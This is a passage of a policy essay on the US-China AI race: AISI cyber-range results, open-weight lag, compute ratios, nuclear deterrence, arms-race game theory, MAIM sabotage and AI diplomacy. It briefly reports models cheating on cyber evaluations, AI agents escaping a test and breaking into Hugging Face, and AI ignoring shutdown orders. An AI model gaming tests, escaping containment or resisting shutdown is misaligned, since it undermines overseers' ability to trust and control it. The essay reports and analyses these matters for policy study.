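AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range has separate zones for office work, administration and research, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated malware protection. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI did not deliberately include a route to the goal, and that the NCSC found no complete route when it reviewed the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released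 in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the July model, never solved it. The median GPT-6.2 run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Even Zero Energy was much less protected than a defended military network. A mistake in the router settings let the models reach internal servers from the start, although the models still had no passwords. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and the range had no security team, cloud services or real users. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, but that matters less here because a government attacking a rival could use a version without them. Scores on all such tests should be treated with some caution, since AISI reported in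 July that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations.

Hiding from defenders may be a more serious limit. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, scoring 100% against 85%, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A spy has to hide to stay inside a network for a year, while an attacker who wants to cut the power on the first night of a war only has to finish before anyone responds. Even so, 15 hours would give an alert team plenty of time to respond.

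The NCSC's Peter Haigh therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. Armed forces depend on many such companies for fuel, transport and parts, so an attacker could do military damage without breaching a classified network.

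### How long Chinese models take to follow

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. But on The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

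Both of those American models came out before the jump in April, and AISI did not claim that Chinese developers would match that jump equally fast. The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July, are mixed. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs, only three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the American government's testing centre, also reports a test in which the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages inside Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

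The second test is probably a better guide to attacks on a well-run military network, where the easy weaknesses should already be gone and an attacker has to build something new. It suggests that the useful lead in cyber is longer than the range results imply. Epoch AI similarly notes that benchmarks can hide a large gap between leading models when those models score close to the maximum. The lead is still temporary, and Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

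### Repairing flaws before a rival finds them

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January that can find software flaws no earlier model could, and Chinese developers have an equally good one in July. If American agencies and software companies spend two months searching their code and another month writing repairs, they have three months to install the repairs before China can find the same flaws. If the lead were only three months, China would have its model before anyone had installed the repairs.

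Installation is usually the slow part. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists WannaCry among the most damaging attacks to exploit software flaws. Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw about two months before WannaCry spread in May 2017, but many organisations had not installed it. In the example above, a base that took a year to update its systems would be exposed from July until the following April, despite the six-month lead. Publishing a repair can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. The NCSC now wants organisations to repair exposed systems within hours.

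Defenders have begun to use the time. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defensive partners, through Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). In a two-week exercise, AISI used frontier models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration errors, and found and fixed several real ones. The trial was small, and AISI's staff were unusually capable and could change their own system without asking a contractor.

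A lead also helps the attacker. If the NSA uses a better model to enter a foreign network in March, it can leave hidden access that still works after China has an equally good model in July. Attack and defense conflict, because an agency that reports a flaw in widely used software lets Chinese users repair it too. But the benefits of either can outlast the lead, so cyber operations are the best argument that a few months matter.

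Cutting research compute therefore does harm in this field, because it leaves defenders less time for repairs. Holding back a model's public release would give them more time if they got the model straight away and Chinese developers had to wait to copy it.

### Weapons and command

In most military work, the Pentagon takes longer to adopt AI than a lead of months would last. Project Maven took nine years to become a regular item in the defence budget, and the Air Force aims to field its first 500 uncrewed fighters by 2032. Chatbots are the exception, since GenAI.mil spread through the department within months.

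Hegseth's January strategy was supposed to shorten such delays. It set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, which were meant to show small teams competing and improving systems quickly in near-operational conditions. The Pentagon missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Missing one deadline does not prove that the projects failed, but if a demonstration slips from July to January, the delay will be as long as the entire lead over China.

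Under the rule, new models should reach users within 30 days, but people still have to learn what a model is good for. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models, when asked about things that do not exist, invented answers up to 94% of the time. They argue that operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if testers have not found out when it does this. Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, calls for reliable systems but names no office to check them and directs no money to the work.

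A country can adopt AI slowly and still keep its lead if its rival is equally slow. But the time an army needs to adopt a system can vary by years from one system to another, so a difference in adoption delays can easily outweigh a six-month lead.

Even a frontier model that arrived on time would often do little to improve weapons. A drone's guidance software has to run on a small chip, and engineers generally stop changing a missile's software once they have tested it. Better models might help engineers design the next missile, but factories would still need time to build it.

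The effect on command is harder to judge because it is unclear how much faster a newer model makes a planning staff. The Pentagon could find out by running the same exercise with a current model and again with one from six months earlier. It has published no such comparison, and nothing in its record with Maven suggests a difference as large as the one between OpenAI's July and September models on Zero Energy.

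### Nine times the compute

A country can also gain by running more AI, even if its models are no better. If the United States had the ninefold compute advantage that Parrack uses, and its models were only as good as China's, it could run roughly nine times as many AI workers. It could then assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

The ratio grows if the United States does only as much research as China. Count all of China's AI compute as 1 unit and all of America's as 9:

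1. China puts half of its compute into research, which leaves 0.5 units for running models.
2. The United States matches China's research with 0.5 units of its own, which leaves 8.5.
3. The United States can then run 17 times as much AI as China (8.5 ÷ 0.5).

This arithmetic treats American companies as if they shared one research budget. If four of them each matched China's research, they would use 2 units, and the ratio would fall to 14 to 1. If they put half of all American compute into research, the ratio would return to 9 to 1. The ratio of 17 to 1 is partly a result of pacing, because slower research frees chips for other work. In a crisis, China could halve that ratio to 8.5 to 1 by stopping research and using every chip to run models.

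Chips are also an imperfect measure of how much AI each side can run, because some models need less computing than others. In AISI's tests, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far into the network. But on tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, the Chinese model cost $0.28 per task and the American one $12.50. Prices include profit margins and subsidies, but if they even roughly reflect the computing involved, China can make up for part of its chip shortage on work that a cheap model does well.

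More copies can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, nine attempts would succeed at least once about 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹), about as often as a single attempt by the newer Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and ruin the next one. More copies also don't help if the model can't do the task at all, as seems to have been the case for GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. Extra copies therefore help most with tasks like searching code for flaws, where many can work in parallel and a failed attempt does little harm.

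Most American compute also belongs to companies and serves civilian customers. A president could presumably direct some of it to the armed forces in an emergency, but classified work needs approved hardware on closed networks, which the Pentagon is only now asking Congress to fund on a large scale. Remote data centres cannot help a drone that has lost its radio link, and extra AI planners do not make up for a shortage of missiles. The advantage in numbers is more useful for cyber defence, intelligence analysis and logistics, and it would survive a slowdown in research as long as export controls held.

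### Nuclear deterrence

Some people fear that very advanced AI could let one country disarm its rivals, a much larger advantage than an edge in cyber operations. Even a short lead could then decide the balance of power permanently. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle. The United States, Russia and China avoid attacking one another partly because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. To escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or shoot down whatever the rival launched in reply.

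*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, examines how a race to human-level AI would affect the nuclear balance. In it, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would overturn that balance. He thinks AI will provide neither a reliable "splendid first strike" nor a perfect defence, at least against a country that deploys its weapons sensibly. Such a country can use decoys, move its launchers at random, keep its command systems off outside networks and build other ways to deliver a warhead, and an attacker cannot rehearse against its actual forces.

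A first strike is hard to carry out successfully, even with very reliable weapons. If the defender has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). On average two would survive, and two nuclear missiles could kill millions of people.

The calculation would change if a single cyberattack could disable the network that carries launch orders, because the launchers would all fail together. AISI's experience with Zero Energy is a reason not to dismiss this possibility, since experienced designers badly misjudged how long their network would hold. But an attacker would have to stake its survival on a method it had never tried on the real system. A lead of six months is also short compared with the time needed to build submarine-tracking sensors or large numbers of interceptors.

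Fearon concludes that even a state with enormous AI-driven economic and conventional superiority could not safely invade a nuclear peer. The same limit would protect the United States if a slowdown let China move six months ahead, because China would face the same obstacles in trying to disarm American submarines. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or spread propaganda that deeply divides societies. A lead over China does little to prevent either danger.

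Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out that a government might attack first, perhaps by sabotaging data centres or killing researchers, if it thinks its rival will soon be able to carry out a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, also warns that a state in this position may feel an "imperative to strike first". Their concern applies whether or not Fearon is right about the technology, and public talk of a decisive and enduring American advantage could increase the risk.

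Mueller suggests three ways to make such an attack less likely. A country can harden or hide its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival by sharing information or technology. Retaliation is difficult when nobody can prove who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination. Reassurance doesn't require identifying an attacker, but it means telling a rival something about how capable one's models are. An American company guarding its lead may not want to do that.

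Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. But Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks most of the danger comes from a long period when neither side knows how close the other is to human-level AI, so faster and more open progress might be more stable. Her argument depends heavily on openness. If American companies moved faster but still kept their best models private for months, Beijing would still have to guess how close they were, and would have less time to check.

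## What arms-race theory and history say about holding back

Two governments can both want only safety and still end up in an arms race. A state that builds weapons to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they build weapons too, and the first state is no safer than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the classic account of when it leads to a race and when states can escape it.

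Jervis starts from the lack of a world government. Nobody can force a state to keep a promise, and even leaders who mean to keep one cannot bind their successors. States can rarely protect themselves as harmlessly as a person who puts bars on the windows against burglars, which doesn't frighten the neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its sea lanes open. Its foreign secretary thought the navy posed no real danger to Germany, since no victory at sea would bring British troops closer to Berlin, but the Germans saw that the same ships could seize their colonies and trade.

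Leaders who overlook this effect tend to misread their rivals. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed at a hearing that no country had reason to fear the treaty creating NATO unless it was planning an attack. By that reasoning, any rival that objects must be an aggressor. In the argument over Amodei's plan, an American who trusts him may likewise take the Global Times's complaint about a "Cold War playbook" as proof of China's bad faith.

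In Jervis's view, the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Cyber operations come close to this, because the same AI model can find software flaws to repair or to exploit, and repairs are slow. Nuclear missiles on submarines are at the other extreme. They can destroy cities in retaliation but are of little use against other submarines, so one side can add more without threatening the other's ability to hit back.

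### When racing is rational

Simple games show what a country has to believe before racing makes sense. In the tables below, the United States and China each choose to slow down or race. The first number in each box is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China. The ranking of outcomes follows Jervis, but the numbers are invented.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race alone:

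| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China slows, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had slowed.

The stag hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off and catch a rabbit alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a rabbit, so everyone's first choice is to cooperate:

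| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States should race only if it thinks China is likely to race. If *p* is the probability that China slows, slowing is worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half.

Fear of being second raises that threshold. If slowing while China races is worth −4 instead of 0, the United States should slow only when it is more than 83% sure that China will too. A country could then race even though it would prefer that both slow down and thinks its rival probably will.

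Lowering the payoff from mutual racing has the opposite effect. Suppose two countries racing each other would probably lose control of their AI systems, so that mutual racing is worth −1 instead of 1, while being second is still worth 0. Slowing is then better whatever China does. But this assumes that one country racing alone is less dangerous than two. If China would lose control of its AI even without a competitor, American restraint would not prevent the catastrophe. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar argument for going faster.

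Much of the argument about China is therefore about whether advanced AI can be controlled. People who expect to control it, as Trump does, tend to see the first table, and people who doubt that they can see something closer to the second. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes a critic who calls the contest a "suicide race" because both countries lose if either one finishes. Mateusz also points out that the US could finish a race ahead of China and still be no better off than without one.

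If winning alone is the best outcome and mutual racing the worst, the game is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each side then benefits from convincing its rival that it will never slow down. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum may have been doing this when he said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip from Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). But someone who saw a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing, so we can't tell from such statements which game a government thinks it is playing.

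Cooperation is easier when the game repeats. In the first table, a country that cheats on a joint slowdown gains 1 once, but loses 2 in every later round if its rival races from then on. Jervis therefore sees an advantage in dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much before noticing that the other has cheated. This works less well if automated research could turn one round of cheating into a permanent lead, because the victim would have no later round to respond in.

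A country that would be secure even in second place can wait to see what its rival does. Jervis's example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while a supporter thought catastrophe would then be "all but certain". The United States tested its bomb in 1952 and the Soviets had a comparable one by 1955, so it never became clear who was right. If nuclear deterrence holds, as Fearon expects, the United States has similar room to wait on AI today.

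### How a lead pays for safety

Countries and companies can also race more or less carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, then working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treat care as something that competitors trade for speed:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI and wins.
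- With probability *s* the winner's AI is safe. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
- A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the loser doesn't mind who wins. When *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *d* to the follower, because that is the chance its AI will be safe. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower gains by undercutting the leader if *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore keep its safety at *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same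 formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader can keep its safety at 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it can keep its safety at 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can maintain complete safety.

This supports Amodei's view that a bigger lead makes room for caution, but it also shows how his plan could fail. Suppose tighter export controls raise the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3, and China's resentment raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. Safety stays at 0.4, so the controls haven't improved it. If enmity rises to 1 instead, safety falls to 0.3.

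The model also suggests why rivalry between friendly companies can be dangerous. If one American company leads another by only 0.02, the leader can hold its safety at no more than 0.1, even when enmity between them is as low as 0.2. That is lower than in either example with a lead of 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when the size of the lead is a matter of luck. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

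| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

More teams increase the danger here, partly because the best team is less likely to be far ahead. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell when a small cut in safety would win it. This does not count against the United States and China sharing test results, since each already knows roughly how good its own models are. For them, the useful comparison is between the bottom two rows, where learning about the rival makes no difference to the danger at full enmity and reduces it at half enmity. This gives some support to Kreps's case for openness, at least between rivals who do not see each other's success as a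 catastrophe.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to convert a six-month lead into a value of *d*. The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, which Horowitz, Ding and Dafoe would dispute. It also treats the leader's capability as fixed, whereas Chinese developers improve theirs partly by copying American models.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suggests that developers may need some safety to make their systems effective. An AI system that invents answers or ignores a shutdown order is a poor military tool as well as a dangerous one, so some safety work would help a team compete. But a month of testing before release does delay a team, and the model fits that kind of safety work best.

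The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real leaders don't, and those who think the danger is small will cut safety further than the model predicts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of their simplifications, including equal enmity between all teams and perfectly clear information.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that cannot trust its rival to slow its AI development might threaten to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such threats are already the default. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

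Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger it. They also reject an American crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The United States could use such an AI to dominate China, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect China to disable the project before it finishes, and they expect the United States to do the same to a Chinese one. Since both governments know this, neither should try to build superintelligence this way.

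The attacks could escalate in steps:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage training data, model parameters or chips.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Defending against all this would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders could still sabotage it.

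This threat makes racing alone less attractive. Suppose successful sabotage cuts the reward for racing alone in the first table from 4 to 1. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, racing alone is worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from slowing together once *q* is above one third. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, even without a treaty. Each side still has to expect the other to hold back before doing so itself, but neither has as much to gain by cheating.

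*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the threat of sabotage only works if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it. The paper lists several past cases of sabotage, including Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against those of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but they are weak precedents for a standoff because none of the targets could sabotage the American programme in return. Sabotage also failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

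Secrecy also makes deterrence harder. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for an attack. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will not be deterred by it. It might also blame an ordinary failure on sabotage and retaliate against an innocent country.

Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if data centres became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, China would have to threaten missile strikes on American soil over a training run. Washington might not believe the threat, or might believe it and strike first.

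It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, but models improve gradually, in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on which projects are dangerous and to allow inspections. That would help, but it requires much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace. Trump's aim of an enduring advantage makes agreement harder, because MAIM predicts that a rival will try to sabotage such a goal.

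### The naval treaty of 1922

Rivals can agree to limit an arms race, at least for a while. In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their largest warships, and Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of America's.

Jervis explains that Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for greater safety at home. Any American fleet able to protect the Philippines, then an American colony, could also threaten Japan, so the United States promised not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Without strong bases there, an American fleet would have had to cross an ocean before it could attack, and Japanese cruisers and submarines would have worn it down on the way.

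Japan still resented the ratio. At a naval conference in 1930, its spokesman said that the United States could attack if Japan had 60% as many heavy cruisers as the Americans, but not if Japan had 70%. American naval officers privately agreed that a ten-to-six ratio endangered Japan's control of its home waters. So a seemingly small difference mattered a great deal to both navies. Japan left the treaty limits at the end of 1936 and attacked Pearl Harbor five years later.

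The treaty is a precedent for an AI agreement that preserves the leader's advantage. China might accept one if it got something as valuable as the American promise about fortifications. An offer that let the United States keep its lead and tighten its chip controls would give China much less than Japan received.

The naval comparison fails in other ways too. Distance made a smaller fleet good enough for defence, but it does not protect a computer network. Battleships, unlike AI models, also take years to build and are easy to count. Even with battleships limited, the navies found other ways to compete. They built more cruisers, and the United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, the ships that would matter most in the next war. A limit on research compute could similarly push developers towards methods that need fewer chips.

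### Biological weapons

The United States has also given up a weapon and then been cheated. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

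This is the best historical support for Dodge and Hochberg's distrust, which they base on Soviet breaches of arms treaties. It also shows how the security dilemma can persist even after one side makes an honest concession. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had simply hidden their programme better.

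But the United States lost little militarily by giving up biological weapons, because they are slow and unpredictable and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In Jervis's terms, being exploited would have done so little harm that Nixon did not need to trust Moscow. The United States would lose more by slowing frontier AI, because the Pentagon wants newer models and the economy uses them too.

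American restraint did not make the Soviet germ weapons programme any safer. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Advocates of restraint who fear losing control of AI face the same problem with Chinese data centres. A large AI data centre is much harder to hide than a germ weapons plant, which can pass for a vaccine factory, so the comparison is weaker on concealment.

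### The missile gap and the lead that is never enough

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 could also carry a warhead, and American intelligence predicted the Soviets might have hundreds of such missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States already had.

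The build-up continued anyway, and the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country had built a larger force than it needed because it could not be sure what the Soviets were planning. The American build-up helped produce the threat that Americans had feared. The Soviets were expanding their own force by 1967 and had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States by about 1970.

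Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the AI race to the Cold War arms race and wants the United States and China to move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control. The history is less encouraging, because the superpowers did not agree to cap their missiles until 1972, after the Cuban crisis had brought them close to war and the Soviet Union had caught up.

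Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks a similar fear keeps Americans from slowing down now. On a trip to Washington, she heard several people say that the United States would be more comfortable with pacing if it were further ahead. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit.

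Qian blames a bundle of weak arguments that people use to dismiss evidence of the American lead:

- *Talent.* People point to well-known researchers who have gone back to China. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- *Electricity.* China generates about twice as much as the United States. Almost two-thirds of it goes to industry, though, and extra power cannot replace missing chips.
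- *Data.* China is said to have more data because of state surveillance. But only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train largely on the same Western internet.

In each case, she argues, people mistake resources or government ambitions for actual ability. The claims about AI resemble those about the missile gap in the 1950s, when Americans treated what Soviet factories might build as if it already existed. Officials today can be confident and frightened at once. In the same Brookings episode as Burgum's warning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially". This fits Jervis's view that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are.

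Qian's evidence about Washington is anecdotal, and wanting a larger lead is sometimes rational. In the precipice model, a larger lead allows more safety until the lead equals the enmity, after which it adds none. But nobody can measure either quantity, so a nervous official can always claim that the country has not reached that point. Some of the advantages Qian dismisses could also matter beyond the year or two she has in mind. Abundant electricity, for example, will be more useful to China if it learns to make enough advanced chips.

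Another difference is that the missile gap rested on missing facts, which satellites supplied. Researchers already measure the AI gap every few months, and the United States is ahead by nearly every estimate, so another benchmark is unlikely to calm anyone. Additional missiles also bring diminishing benefits, because a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another hundred. A few extra months in AI could become more valuable if models begin to speed up their own development, so today's officials have a better reason to want a larger lead than their predecessors had to want more missiles.

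Naming a sufficient lead in advance would at least show whether officials are prepared to stop somewhere. The missile build-up under Kennedy suggests that politics would influence the number. Some of his advisers thought a few hundred Minuteman missiles would be enough, but McNamara reportedly settled on about 1,000 because he doubted Congress would accept fewer.

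## Whether China would slow too, and whether anyone could check

If the AI race is a stag hunt, the United States needs reason to believe that China would slow down too. Chinese officials have given it little reason to think so. They want AI to stay under human control and will discuss its dangers, but they have not offered to develop it more slowly.

### Beijing's position

After American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had just called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world, and Guo seems to have been answering that charge more than the idea of a limit. Two weeks later, another spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about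 AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

China's proposals go back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It asserts that every country has an equal right to develop AI, favours writing the rules at the United Nations, and opposes blocs that keep others from the technology. It also calls for AI to remain under human control. Xi said the same to Trump in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), so he was restating established policy rather than making a concession. The initiative sets no limit on compute or model capabilities.

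Beijing sees American chip controls as a limit that already applies only to China. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports the Commerce Ministry's complaint on 1 December that the new rules on remote computing were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. Three days later Guo warned of a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. It is unlikely to help that Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks while his department helped write the remote-access rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

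Inspection also raises suspicions of spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' view that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gives Beijing good reason to say little in such talks. China has long refused to join nuclear limits while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than its own, partly because secrecy helps protect a small force. But it does admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules are the same for every member. China may therefore object less to inspectors than to an agreement that would keep it in second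 place.

China has some reasons to want a limit. Its ruling party insists on political control, so it should dislike AI that nobody controls. The American models that are best at finding software flaws can also find them in Chinese networks. According to Gulf News, Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking, so it already treats some models as dangerous. China could also keep improving its chip factories during a pause in training. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent's estimate that China's home-grown chips are "probably many years behind", which makes time to catch up valuable.

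The reasons to expect China to refuse are at least as strong. A limit that froze both countries where they stand would formalize China's inferior position, and its companies would lose the chance to overtake American ones. They may also feel less need for a bargain over chips than they did a year ago. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. China would probably be more willing to accept a limit that let it catch up, but the United States would then lose its lead.

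### The September summit and what followed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round was due in November.

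The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether this was an act of war. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that no deliberate attack is under way. A hotline lets the two governments call each other, although one that really was attacking could use it to claim an accident. Stephen Wu, an investor also quoted by The Straits Times, asks what counts as an incident and who would answer the hotline at each end.

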